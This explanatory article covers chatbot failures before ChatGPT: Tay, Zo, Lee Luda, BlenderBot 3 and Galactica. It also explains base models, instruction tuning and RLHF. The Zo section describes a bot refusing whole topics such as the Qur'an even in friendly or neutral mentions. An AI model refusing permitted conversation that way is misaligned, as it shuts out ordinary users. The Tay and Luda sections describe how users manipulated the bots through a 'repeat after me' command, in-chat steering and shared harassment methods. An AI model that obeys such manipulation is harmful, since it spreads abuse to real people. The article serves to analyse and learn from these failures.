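# Language model demos that failed in public before ChatGPT, and what tuning changed afterward

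## How chatbots were built before ChatGPT, and what instruction tuning and RLHF add

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most chatbots today run on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. Between 2016 and 2022, Microsoft, Meta and the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab each opened a chatbot or language model to the public, and each drew complaints about bigotry or invented facts. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose underlying model had been further trained with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People often credit that training with making chatbots presentable, and they usually see the earlier failures as typical of what came before it.

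| System | Maker | Launch | Time until public access ended | Main complaint | Withdrawn over its output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Microsoft | 23 March 2016 | Less than two days | Racist and abusive tweets | Yes |
| Lee Luda | Scatter Lab | 23 December 2020 | About 20 days | Hostile remarks about lesbians and other minorities | Yes |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | 5 August 2022 | Still open more than three months later | Jewish stereotypes and other offensive replies | No |
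| Galactica | Meta | 15 November 2022 | Three days | Plausible but false scientific text | Yes |

Two days after launching Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter, Microsoft reported in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the bot was offline and blamed a coordinated attack by some of its users. Lee Luda, a Facebook Messenger chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, drew 750,000 users in 20 days, according to PinkNews' *AI chatbot Lee Luda pulled after it started 'really hating' lesbians* (2021). Galactica was more a writing tool for scientists than a chatbot, and it closed on 17 November 2022, according to VentureBeat (2023).

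Meta kept the BlenderBot 3 demo running despite its offensive replies. Within days of the launch, Fortune (2022) and others reported replies that repeated stereotypes about Jews. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, then added a note to the launch post, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), calling the replies painful to see and defending the public demo as a necessary part of the research. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations that the demo collected between 5 August and 17 November 2022, and their released data include later ones.

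### Retrieval chatbots, generative chatbots and base models

A retrieval chatbot picks its reply from a store of existing sentences. If a user types "I failed my exam", the program looks for the most similar earlier message and sends back the stored reply to it, perhaps "Oh no, was it the maths one?" A person originally wrote that reply to somebody else. Replies of this kind tend to sound natural, and a developer who finds a vile one can delete it from the store. But they can also bring a stranger's prejudices or private details into a new conversation.

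A generative chatbot generates its reply word by word and can produce sentences that nobody ever wrote. Developers can't prevent a vile reply by deleting an entry, because the tendency to produce it comes from the model's parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted during training.

The word "retrieval" can mislead here, since many generative chatbots look things up. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe a bot that decided whether a message called for an internet search, wrote the query, copied a relevant passage from the results, and then composed its answer. BlenderBot 3 was a generative chatbot because the model wrote the answer itself.

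A generative chatbot is usually built on a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text, before any training in how to behave. During training, the model receives the beginning of a real document and assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or fragment of a word, that might come next. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50 percent and 4.6 if it was 1 percent. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty over billions of documents, which makes it good at imitating the kinds of text in them.

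Given the invented prompt "Comment under a news story: Everybody knows people from Eastfield are", a language model might assign a probability of 9 percent to "thieves", 7 percent to "lazy" and 1 percent to "lovely" (these figures are also invented), because web comments that begin this way rarely continue with praise. A program that draws words in proportion to these probabilities will write an insult far more often than a compliment. If the comment runs on, a crime statistic may well follow, since commenters often back up insults with figures, but nothing ties that figure to any record. If the prompt instead begins "From the Eastfield welcome leaflet:", the same model with the same parameters will write compliments, which may be no truer. Both continuations match the kind of text in the prompt, which is what training rewarded, and the training penalty has no term for truth or decency.

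A base model is easy to steer because it continues whatever prompt it is given. A user who writes like a bigot gets the continuation that a bigot's text would have, even though the model has no settled hostility. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the problem as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next token of a webpage is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

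Ross Taylor, who worked on Galactica, wrote a year after its release that the team had put out a "demo of a base model without checks" (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2023). The model's training text was better than most, because Meta's researchers curated a corpus of scientific knowledge instead of taking an unsorted crawl of the web (*Galactica*, 2022). But a model trained mostly on papers will continue a false claim in the style of a paper, which makes the error harder to spot.

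### Instruction tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The model can still be trained to predict the next token and penalized for its errors, with only the text changed. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples of requests paired with good answers. After enough of these examples, the most likely continuation of a request is an answer. For the Eastfield case, a training example might pair the question "What are people from Eastfield like?" with a reply that a town of forty thousand has all kinds of people, followed by something useful about the place.

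The source of the training pairs matters a lot. Two sets from 2021, FLAN and T0, recast existing collections of language exercises (sorting, translating, answering set questions) as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues instead hired about 40 contractors to write model answers to requests, some sent in by users of OpenAI's models and others written by the contractors. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time, on each kind of data. Raters judged the results from about a million FLAN or T0 examples slightly worse than those from the contractors' set, which was built on some 13,000 prompts. The researchers' explanation is that classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of what customers wanted, against 57 percent for open-ended writing and brainstorming. The test somewhat favoured the contractors' set, because the test prompts came from users of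 OpenAI's models, as did some of the requests in that set.

BlenderBot 3 falls between a base model and a tuned assistant. Shuster and colleagues started from OPT-175B, a base model with 175 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on public datasets of conversations and questions, corrections that paid workers had made to earlier bots' replies, and dialogues meant to teach it to recover gracefully after giving offence. Its training therefore included human feedback but not RLHF.

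### RLHF in three steps

An example answer gives the model one good reply to imitate but doesn't show which bad replies are worse than others. For many requests, people also find it easier to choose between two answers than to write the best one. RLHF uses those choices to train the model. OpenAI's fullest public account of this training before ChatGPT came from Ouyang and colleagues, who called their models InstructGPT. Xu and colleagues noted in 2023 that OpenAI had published no paper explaining how ChatGPT itself worked.

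In instruction tuning, people write good answers to a set of requests, and developers fine-tune the base model on these examples.

**A reward model trained on comparisons.** The model from the first step writes several answers to the same request, and a person ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed each rater between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so a single sitting produces a lot of data. The developers then train a reward model, a second model whose job is to predict how people would rate an answer. It reads a request *x* and an answer *y* and puts out one number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The difference between two such numbers fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

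$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Suppose the request is the question about Eastfield, A is the civil answer and B is an insult. Partway through training, the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.3. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + *e*^−1.2), or about 77 percent. The odds are about 3.3 to 1, and the difference in scores is the natural logarithm of those odds.

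A rater then picks A or B, and the penalty is again a negative logarithm. If the rater picks A, the penalty is −ln 0.77, about 0.26, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater picks B, the penalty is −ln 0.23, about 1.46, and training pushes the scores towards each other more than three times as hard. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both would not change the 77 percent. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scale afterwards so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

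Human preferences are a noisy training signal. Ouyang and colleagues' trained raters agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons, and the reward model predicted the choices of raters it had not learned from about 70 percent of the time. The preferences also depend on who the raters are and what instructions they follow. During training, these raters were told to put helpfulness to the user first, even where a request might be harmful; they were told to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The formula has no term for insults or errors, so the reward model penalises them only as far as the raters did.

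**Reinforcement learning against the reward model.** The model from the first step receives a request and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human looks at these answers. Left alone, the process would find odd texts that the reward model overrates, so the developers subtract a charge for straying. The quantity to maximise is

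$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where the fraction compares how likely the answer is under the model in training with how likely it was under the model from the first step, and *β* sets the size of the charge. If an answer has become 100 times likelier than it was at the start, the logarithm is 4.6. With *β* at 0.1, a score of 1.5 shrinks to 1.04.

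Each training episode in Ouyang and colleagues' set-up consisted of one request and one reply. Only 8.4 percent of the requests in their reward model's data were chat. The procedure did not train the model for long conversations in which a user wears a system down over dozens of messages.

A chatbot can be trained with a reward model without using RLHF. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on users' and paid workers' judgments of replies as good or bad, then had it label BlenderBot 3's past replies. They used ordinary training, with no reinforcement learning, to make the good replies more likely and the bad ones less likely. In their tests, learning from judged replies worked better than copying users. In a smaller version of the bot, adding everything that users had typed to the training data lowered the share of acceptable replies from 83 percent to 79 percent. Adding the bot's own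 replies, labeled by the reward model, raised it to 90 percent. The reward model also judged which replies were acceptable, which biases the second result upward, but a separate measure of overlap with expert-written answers moved in the same direction.

### Safeguards that are not tuning

Here, "tuning" means instruction tuning and RLHF, both of which change the model's parameters. A public chatbot usually has other protections too, so an acceptable reply may have nothing to do with tuning.

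Filtering the training data happens before the base model exists. Ouyang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Ngo and colleagues removed documents likely to be followed by phrases from a list of offensive ones. The resulting model wrote less harmful text but was slightly worse at modelling language. Microsoft wrote that it had done "a lot of filtering" on Tay, but did not specify whether it filtered what the bot learned from or what it posted.

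A safety classifier is a separate model that checks messages and replaces those it flags as unsafe. BlenderBot 3 used one, along with a list of forbidden keywords, to screen both the user's messages and its own. If a user had typed the Eastfield comment and either check had flagged it, the bot would have changed the subject, but the language model would have been just as capable of writing the insult. Xu and colleagues call the classifier a "second line of defense", and theirs missed some unsafe messages. On labelled conversations from the demo, it scored 51 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of unsafe messages a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Retraining on demo data raised the score to 98. The score of 51 understates how well the classifier worked, because it had already screened those conversations and the unsafe replies left in them were the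 ones it had missed.

Xu and colleagues also tried training the language model itself to answer unsafe messages with a stock sentence about a sensitive subject. A user would see much the same reply as with a classifier, but the fine-tuned behaviour is stored in the model's parameters, so it remains if someone switches the classifier off.

Blocking topics is a cruder method. BlenderBot 3 gave prepared messages when a conversation turned to self-harm or to medical matters such as covid, regardless of what the model would have written. A limit on the number of messages per session gives a hostile user fewer chances to provoke a bad reply.

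Terms of use restrict only the user. Meta required people who tried BlenderBot 3 to be over 18, to accept that the bot might make untrue or offensive statements, and to promise not to deliberately provoke offensive ones. Even so, Xu and colleagues classed about three in ten of the demo's conversations as adversarial, meaning that users tried to provoke bad replies or were abusive themselves. Galactica's demo carried four disclaimers about made-up content, and Taylor conceded that they had not worked.

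## Tay, March 2016

Microsoft launched Tay on the morning of 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. The name stood for "thinking about you". The company wanted to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, and it gave the bot the manner of a teenage girl, with slang, emoji and a boast of "zero chill". Tay told jokes, shared horoscopes and commented on selfies, according to *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a study of how Twitter users reacted to it. Lili Cheng, who ran the lab that developed the bot, predicted that Tay was "going to offend somebody", as Bass (2016) reported in *Clippy's Back*, a Bloomberg Businessweek article.

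### Sixteen hours online and an accidental return

Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). Over 16 hours, that is about 100 a minute. Neff and Nagy put the total at more than 93,000. By the end of the month, the account had over 200,000 followers.

At about 2 p.m. Eastern time, someone posted about Tay on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The thread drew 315 replies, according to Know Your Meme. Users there fed the bot Nazi slogans and other provocations and shared screenshots of the results. That day Tay tweeted praise for Hitler, a call for genocide, and abuse of named people, including the game developer Zoe Quinn. Supporters of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in gaming, had been targeting Quinn since 2014. According to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned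 Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016), Quinn told Microsoft's designers that anyone who doesn't ask how a product could hurt someone has failed.

Just after midnight Tay signed off with "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". Microsoft spent the next hours deleting the worst tweets. On 25 March Peter Lee, who headed Microsoft Research, apologised on the company's blog and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the abuse. He promised to bring Tay back only when his team could better anticipate malicious users.

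Tay came back five days later by accident. On 30 March it tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Those tweets mentioned Tay's own username, so they also filled its followers' feeds. Microsoft took the bot down again, made the account private and blamed a slip during testing, according to Fortune (2016). Microsoft never relaunched Tay, though Bass reported on 30 March that the company still hoped to do so once it could make the bot safe, and that Satya Nadella, its chief executive, had emailed the team to "keep pushing".

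### How Tay worked

Microsoft never published a technical description of Tay. Its information page, quoted by The Washington Times (2016), mentioned "relevant public data", AI, and material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft also called the data "modeled, cleaned, and filtered", but didn't say what the data were or what the filters removed. It also didn't explain how one user's message could affect a later reply to another, which would settle most of the arguments about the case. New America's essay *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) criticised this secrecy because it left outsiders unable to check the training data for bias.

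The most useful clue to how Tay worked is XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014. Neff and Nagy report that Tay ran on the same technology. XiaoIce searched a store of recorded conversations for exchanges resembling the user's message, then ranked the possible answers. Its developers claimed that the store covered 51 percent of common human conversations. If Tay worked the same way, it was at least partly a retrieval chatbot.

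Tay may also have recombined the text it found. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, described the process as "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words" and thought "learning" was too generous a word for it. Hammond was judging from the outside, and an anonymous blog commenter who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay called it "a search engine". Both described a system very different from the large base models that developers later tuned, which did not exist in 2016.

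Microsoft had also added fixed rules. Tay gave prepared answers about Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. When one user pressed it to support the Gamergate campaign, it first replied "i think i do". It later told several people, in nearly the same words, that "Gamer Gate sux" and all genders are equal. The Washington Post's reporter took this as a sign that staff had stepped in during the day. If a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever the user wrote next.

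### The tweets that users dictated

In most retellings, users taught Tay to hate. Microsoft encouraged this reading before and after the launch. On the first day, a developer told BuzzFeed that the bot would get smarter the more people talked to it. Walker (2016), writing in Reason, discussed this claim alongside the repeat command. On 24 March the company attributed the offensive tweets to the same process, saying that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". The BBC's *Tay* concluded from the apology that the bot's views came from "nurture, not nature". Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a university teaching case, still introduces Tay as a bot meant to get smarter by talking with users.

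Users dictated many of Tay's worst tweets. *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, describes how they did it. A user typed "repeat after me", Tay agreed to do its best, the user supplied a vile sentence, and Tay posted it. The user then took a screenshot of Tay's post alone, so that the sentence seemed to be Tay's own. The blogger claimed to have analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that the objectionable ones were almost always dictated. He published only a small sample, which he admitted was not random, so his "almost always" is hard to check. But The Verge's reporter also searched the tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies.

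Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, went through the 4chan threads about Tay for his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He put the first thread at 11:00, which matches Know Your Meme's time if he was using Pacific time. For almost six hours the board's users provoked Tay more or less at random, and Thomas saw no sign that they had corrupted it. At about 16:50 one user stumbled on "repeat after me", and five minutes later another posted instructions. If Thomas's times are Pacific, Tay stayed online for roughly four more hours.

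Thomas at first believed that Tay also learned the sentences users dictated and reused them in other conversations. He looked for examples, found none, and withdrew the claim on the same page within hours. Microsoft had by then deleted many of the tweets, so his failure to find reuse is weaker evidence than a search of the company's logs would be. He also pointed out that he had no access to Tay's code.

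Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) traced Tay's "repeat after me" command to ALICE, a free chatbot whose hand-written rules anyone can copy. The post's own test weakens the "smoking gun" claim. A public version of ALICE answered "repeat after me" with three dots, and a rule file found online had a reply telling the user to stop playing word games. ALICE echoed users only when they wrote "repeat this". Microsoft's programmers may have borrowed and altered such a rule, or written their own.

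Whatever its origin, a command that copies a user's words can work without any understanding of what they mean. Instruction tuning and RLHF change how a model composes or chooses its answers, so they could not have fixed a command that skipped that step. Microsoft would have had to remove the command or check its output before Tay posted it.

### The tweets that Tay composed

Tay wrote some of its offensive tweets without users dictating them. When a user who had been making small talk asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". An article archived by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, cites this reply as its example of Tay having "internalized" language from trolls.

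Tay's reply linking Ricky Gervais, Hitler and atheism does not show that 4chan users taught it the association. People had been bringing Hitler into online arguments about atheism for years before Tay's launch, so the association could easily have come from the public data Microsoft collected. Thomas thought the sentence looked typical of software that strings together words that often occur near each other. He suggested that a question about Christianity might have produced a line about Gervais learning religion from Jesus. Alternatively, a person may have written all or most of the sentence as a joke, and Tay retrieved it. In either case, Tay could produce something offensive without a command or any help from 4chan.

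Another reply shows how a retrieval chatbot can go wrong even if none of its stored replies is offensive in itself. Asked whether the Holocaust happened, Tay answered "It was made up" and added an emoji of clapping hands. The sentence is harmless as an answer about a film plot or a celebrity rumour, so a developer checking stored replies for bigotry would have no reason to delete it. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether Tay picked the sentence from a store, but the reply is what one would expect from a program that matches the form of a question but not its subject.

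Tay also contradicted itself. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also said "i love feminism now". When given the name of Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former athlete, it called her a hero in one reply and denied that she was a real woman in another. The Verge checked that nobody had dictated either reply. If trolls had converted Tay to their opinions, its answers should have become more consistent. They look more like sentences from many people with different views, though some of those people could have been that day's users.

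Tay's reply about Donald Trump comes closest to showing that it reused other people's words. When a user baited it with praise for Trump, Tay answered that it had "heard ppl saying i wouldn't mind trump, he gets the job done", a tweet preserved in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*. "Heard ppl saying" looks like a frame for passing on other people's words, which may have come from users that day or from older tweets. Proof that users taught Tay would require a phrase that one user introduced and Tay later repeated to someone else without being told to.

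Users can teach a chatbot to produce offensive text. Thomas quotes a hobbyist whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after he switched it on, and who traced the change through its logs to one vitriolic user. Months later the bot still lapsed occasionally. Hammond also understood Tay to be designed to work users' text into its replies and tweets. Tay may have picked up some phrases during its 16 hours online, but the public evidence for that is thin. There is strong evidence that users dictated many of the worst tweets. Meta's researchers later used BlenderBot 3 to test learning from hostile users directly.

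### What Microsoft had tested

Lee wrote that his team had tested Tay with many kinds of users and stress-tested it to make talking to it "a positive experience". Those tests checked whether ordinary people enjoyed the bot, whereas in red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Lee added that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He never named the oversight. He also wrote of a "vulnerability", a word that suits a stray command better than it suits learning from the public, which was the bot's advertised purpose.

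Cheng gave Bass a broader explanation, saying the team had been "overfocused" on technical challenges when much of the difficulty was social. Thomas disagreed with both of them. He thought ordinary quality control had failed, because a routine review of the bot's rules should have caught a command that let any stranger dictate its posts, even if no one at Microsoft had anticipated trolls. If he was right, the failure had little to do with AI. Hammond granted that a list of forbidden terms or a human moderator would have helped, but he thought such fixes only hid the fact that Tay did not understand what it was posting. He wanted a bot that could recognise when someone was trying to trick it and call the person out.

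### XiaoIce, and why it fared better

Microsoft had reason to expect success. Lee wrote that some 40 million people were using XiaoIce, and that its popularity had made the company wonder whether a similar bot would appeal in a very different culture. Neff and Nagy give 20 million registered users for 2016. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Gao, Li and colleagues, 2018), written entirely by Microsoft employees, reports over 660 million users since launch.

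Censorship is the usual explanation for the difference between Tay and XiaoIce. An essay from Santa Clara University's ethics centre argued that a chatbot "learns different lessons" in a country where the state monitors social media, and that people who must censor themselves may also find a bot's artificial voice less jarring. New America's essay also noted that speech was more restricted where XiaoIce operated. Censorship probably explains part of the gap, since Chinese users had good reason not to make a bot post about politics. But this explanation assumes that Tay's trouble came from what it absorbed. Japan would be the obvious comparison, because Microsoft ran a related bot there, called Rinna, with less censorship than in China. Lee mentioned lessons from Japan but didn't describe them.

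The two bots also served different purposes. Zhou and colleagues describe XiaoIce as a companion that should satisfy the need for affection and belonging. They optimised it for long-term engagement, measured in conversational turns per session, and it averaged 23. People wrote to XiaoIce about heartbreak and lost jobs, and someone who confides in a bot has little reason to trick it into praising Hitler. Tay had a cheeky persona and a public Twitter account, which gave pranksters an audience. On Kik, an offensive reply would have reached only one person unless that person shared it.

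A simpler possibility is that XiaoIce had no command like "repeat after me", or had one that nobody publicised. Nobody has published a comparison of the two bots' rules. If that command caused most of the damage, differences between Chinese and American users explain much less than commentators supposed.

### Zo and its forbidden subjects

Microsoft released a successor, Zo, in December 2016. It was available only on Kik at first, which kept it away from Twitter's crowds. Fortune (2016) wrote that it was unclear why Microsoft had chosen a single messaging app or what it hoped to learn. Zo later expanded to several other services, including Facebook Messenger and Twitter.

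Microsoft tried to keep Zo out of trouble by having it refuse whole topics. When a user mentioned the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, Zo declined to continue, whether the remark was hostile, neutral or friendly, but it would talk about Christianity. In July 2018 Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin described this pattern in Quartz and called Zo "politically correct to the worst possible extreme". Blocking a word is unfair because it shuts out a Muslim user mentioning her faith along with a troll attacking it. It most often affects people for whom the word is part of daily life, while the 4chan users who had gone after Tay would have lost only a bot to provoke.

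Blocking did not make Zo's own replies safe either. In July 2017 BuzzFeed News reported that Zo had called the Qur'an "very violent" in a conversation about healthcare and had given an opinion on the capture of Osama bin Laden. Later that month Zo told Business Insider that Windows 10 was Microsoft's "latest attempt at Spyware". A check on the user's message would not have prevented the Qur'an remark, because the question was about healthcare. To catch it, Microsoft would have needed to check Zo's replies before sending them. Microsoft may have tightened the rules afterwards, since Stuart-Ulin's account of the blocked topics came a year later.

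Microsoft eventually published guidelines for chatbot developers, which VentureBeat presented as a product of the company's experience since Tay. The guidelines advised developers to decide first whether a bot could do its intended job responsibly, and to set limits on its use. Cheng, by then a corporate vice president, said Microsoft followed them itself.

Zo ran for over two and a half years longer than Tay. Microsoft shut it down in stages during 2019, which does not look like a reaction to any one reply. Zo stopped posting on social media on 1 March and stopped chatting on Twitter, Skype and Kik by 7 March. It left Facebook in July and GroupMe, its last service, on 7 September.

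## Lee Luda, December 2020 to January 2021

Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up founded in 2011, first attracted attention with an app that analysed couples' text messages. On 23 December 2020 it launched the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger. The bot had the persona of a 20-year-old female student, 163 centimetres tall, and its name sounds like the Korean for "realized", according to The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021). More than 750,000 people tried it in three weeks, over 80 percent of them teenagers, Lee reported in The Korea Times in *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*. But Pulse's *Korea's controversial AI chatbot Luda to be shut down temporarily* (2021) gives a total of 400,000, and Kim Jong-yoon, Scatter Lab's chief executive, later spoke of 820,000.

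Users soon shared screenshots of hostile replies. When one user brought up lesbians, Luda answered "I really hate them, they look disgusting, and it's creepy", according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021). In other chats, Luda said it "hated" Black people and would "rather die" than live with a disability, and called the people behind the #MeToo movement "just ignorant", according to the South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech*. Lee adds that it called the seats reserved for pregnant women on public transport "disgusting".

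On Friday 8 January, Kim Jong-yoon defended the bot on the company's blog, calling it a work in progress that, like a person, needed time to socialise. On Monday 11 January, the company apologised and announced a temporary suspension. Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) reports that Luda went offline that day, while other outlets say the 12th.

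### How Luda chose its replies

Luda was a retrieval chatbot. *이루다 Overview* (Yoon, 2023), a technical survey by a Hanyang University researcher, describes how Scatter Lab built it. In 2019 the company trained a model called Dialogue-BERT on chat messages alone. It used the design of BERT, a Google language model better suited to comparing and sorting texts than to writing them.

Scatter Lab then fine-tuned the model to find replies in three ways. The first compared the user's message with stored messages. "What shall we have for dinner tonight?" would match a stored question about dinner, and the bot would send the reply stored with it, such as "How about jajangmyeon?" (noodles in black bean sauce). The second scored each stored reply directly against the user's message. The third picked one of 1,384 kinds of reaction to the message, such as "sounds good" or "thank you". By Yoon's rating,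 the first method gave the best replies but covered the fewest messages, and the third gave the worst replies but covered the most.

The 2020 design searched for stored replies close in meaning to the conversation, then ranked them with a larger version of Dialogue-BERT, using up to ten turns of the chat as context. Scatter Lab had grown the model from 100 million to 400 million parameters and its training data from 32 to 400 gigabytes. It also fine-tuned the ranking on replies labelled for "SSA", a measure of whether a reply is sensible and specific. A hateful reply can meet that standard, as "I really hate them" would in answer to a question about lesbians.

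Scatter Lab also cleaned its store of replies, removing duplicates, poor sentences and any that didn't fit the persona. Yoon's survey leaves out the company's policy on abuse, so there may have been other checks.

Luda replied by picking one of about 100 million stored sentences that women in their twenties had sent on KakaoTalk, South Korea's most popular messaging app. That figure comes from the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, as summarised in Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. The company had trained the model that picked the replies on a much larger set of KakaoTalk messages, from users of both sexes.

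Lee puts that larger set at 100 billion messages, but most outlets give 10 billion. Lee's figure probably has an extra zero, since Kim (2021) noted in the same newspaper a month later that Scatter Lab itself had advertised 10 billion. The regulator counted about 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people, an average of nearly 16,000 each.

### Where the prejudice came from

Kim Jong-yoon denied that Luda was a repeat of Tay, Microsoft's Twitter bot. He said Luda would "not immediately apply" users' conversations to its learning system, The Korea Herald reported. The regulator's account supports him, since Luda's store of sentences came from KakaoTalk chats and not from people talking to Luda. Luda therefore had material for hostile replies without hostile users supplying it.

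The Diplomat, by contrast, reported that a "personalization element" allowed users to train Luda, and that they were training it to spread hatred of women, minorities and disabled people. The article doesn't explain how this worked, but the ranking stage may explain it, because it took earlier turns into account. If a user disparaged immigrants for several messages, spiteful replies might have ranked higher in that chat. This would have looked to the user like teaching Luda, even though it stayed the same for everyone else.

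Some people received such replies without obviously trying to provoke them. Vice's *AI Chatbot Shut Down After Learning to Talk Like a Racist Asshole* (2021) reports that Michael Lee, an art critic and former LGBTQ activist, shared a screenshot in which Luda answered a question about lesbians with "disgusting". A screenshot shows only part of a conversation, but given his background, Lee is unlikely to have coached the bot to give a homophobic reply.

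A stored sentence could have been harmless when somebody first typed it, as may also have happened with Tay's answer about the Holocaust. "I really hate them, they look disgusting" names no group, and its writer may have been talking about cockroaches. When asked about transgender people, Luda complained of being asked the same thing again and added "I said I don't like them", the South China Morning Post reported. That could easily have come from a couple's quarrel about something else. Other replies are harder to excuse. A professor's screenshot showed Luda using *heukhyeong*, "black brother", which Vice describes as a racial slur in South Korea. If that reply was a stored sentence, somebody had used the word in a private chat. The ranking model had also learned from billions of real exchanges which replies tend to follow which messages, so it could have absorbed prejudice even where the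 stored sentence was harmless.

Scatter Lab had tried to prevent this with a list of banned words. In *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (채, 2021), an interview published seven months after the suspension, Kim Jong-yoon said that about 2,000 people had tested the bot for six months before launch, and that the company had banned the biased and violent words it found in their conversations. He conceded that 2,000 people were too few to predict what 820,000 would say. More testers would have lengthened the list, but the reply about lesbians contains no slur, and banning words like "hate" or "disgusting" would also keep a bot from complaining about the weather or a bad lunch. One participant in the July 2020 test told Vice that the outcome was "predictable".

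### Users who provoked the bot

Many users did set out to misuse Luda, mostly for sexual chat. Posts on online forums had titles such as "How to make Luda a sex slave" and included screenshots of the results. Vice found male-dominated communities swapping methods for harassing the bot. Some users boasted that they had trained it to talk this way, though they may again have only been steering it within a single chat. This behaviour explains Luda's sexual conversations much better than the remark about lesbians.

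Kim Jong-yoon wrote in January that he had expected users to harass the chatbot, because people had done the same with the company's earlier services. He planned to use hostile messages as training material within the first quarter of 2021, but the company suspended Luda first. Lee Jae-woong, a former chief executive of the ride-sharing company Socar, thought the company had invited the harassment by choosing a 20-year-old woman as the persona, since women of that age are frequent targets. Kim answered that the female version had been ready before the male one.

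The team's gender balance also became an issue. Vice reported that a page on the company's website, later removed, suggested that about 90 percent of the group behind Luda were men. In the August interview, Kim Jong-yoon said that Luda's developers were women in their twenties and thirties who cared about women's rights. Both claims can be true only if they count different groups of staff.

### The private messages

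The second complaint was about where Luda's sentences came from. Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, where people submitted their KakaoTalk chats to learn how fond a partner was of them or to get dating advice. Many were shocked that the company had used those chats to build a chatbot. The person at the other end of each chat might never have heard of the apps. Kim Borami, a lawyer, told Yonhap that the company had not obtained these people's consent to use their information.

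Users also reported replies from Luda that appeared to reveal private details, including names, addresses and bank account numbers. Scatter Lab said in January that its algorithms had erased real names but had missed some, depending on the context. In an interview in August, Kim Jong-yoon said the company had stripped all letters and numbers from the database, and that of about 20 disputed screenshots, 19 were "either manipulated or mosaics" (by "mosaics" he probably meant pixelated images). He gave no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier admission that it had missed some names.

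The complaints about privacy and hateful replies both arose because Luda sent users sentences that strangers had written, but they need different remedies. If Scatter Lab had asked every user for permission and deleted every name, Luda could still have called lesbians disgusting, and removing every hateful sentence would still have left it repeating messages that people had written for somebody else.

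### The regulator's ruling

On 28 April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission found Scatter Lab guilty of eight violations of the privacy law. It was the regulator's first action against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. The penalty was 103.3 million won (about $92,900), or about 15 cents for each of the 600,000 people whose messages the company had used. It consisted of a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million won.

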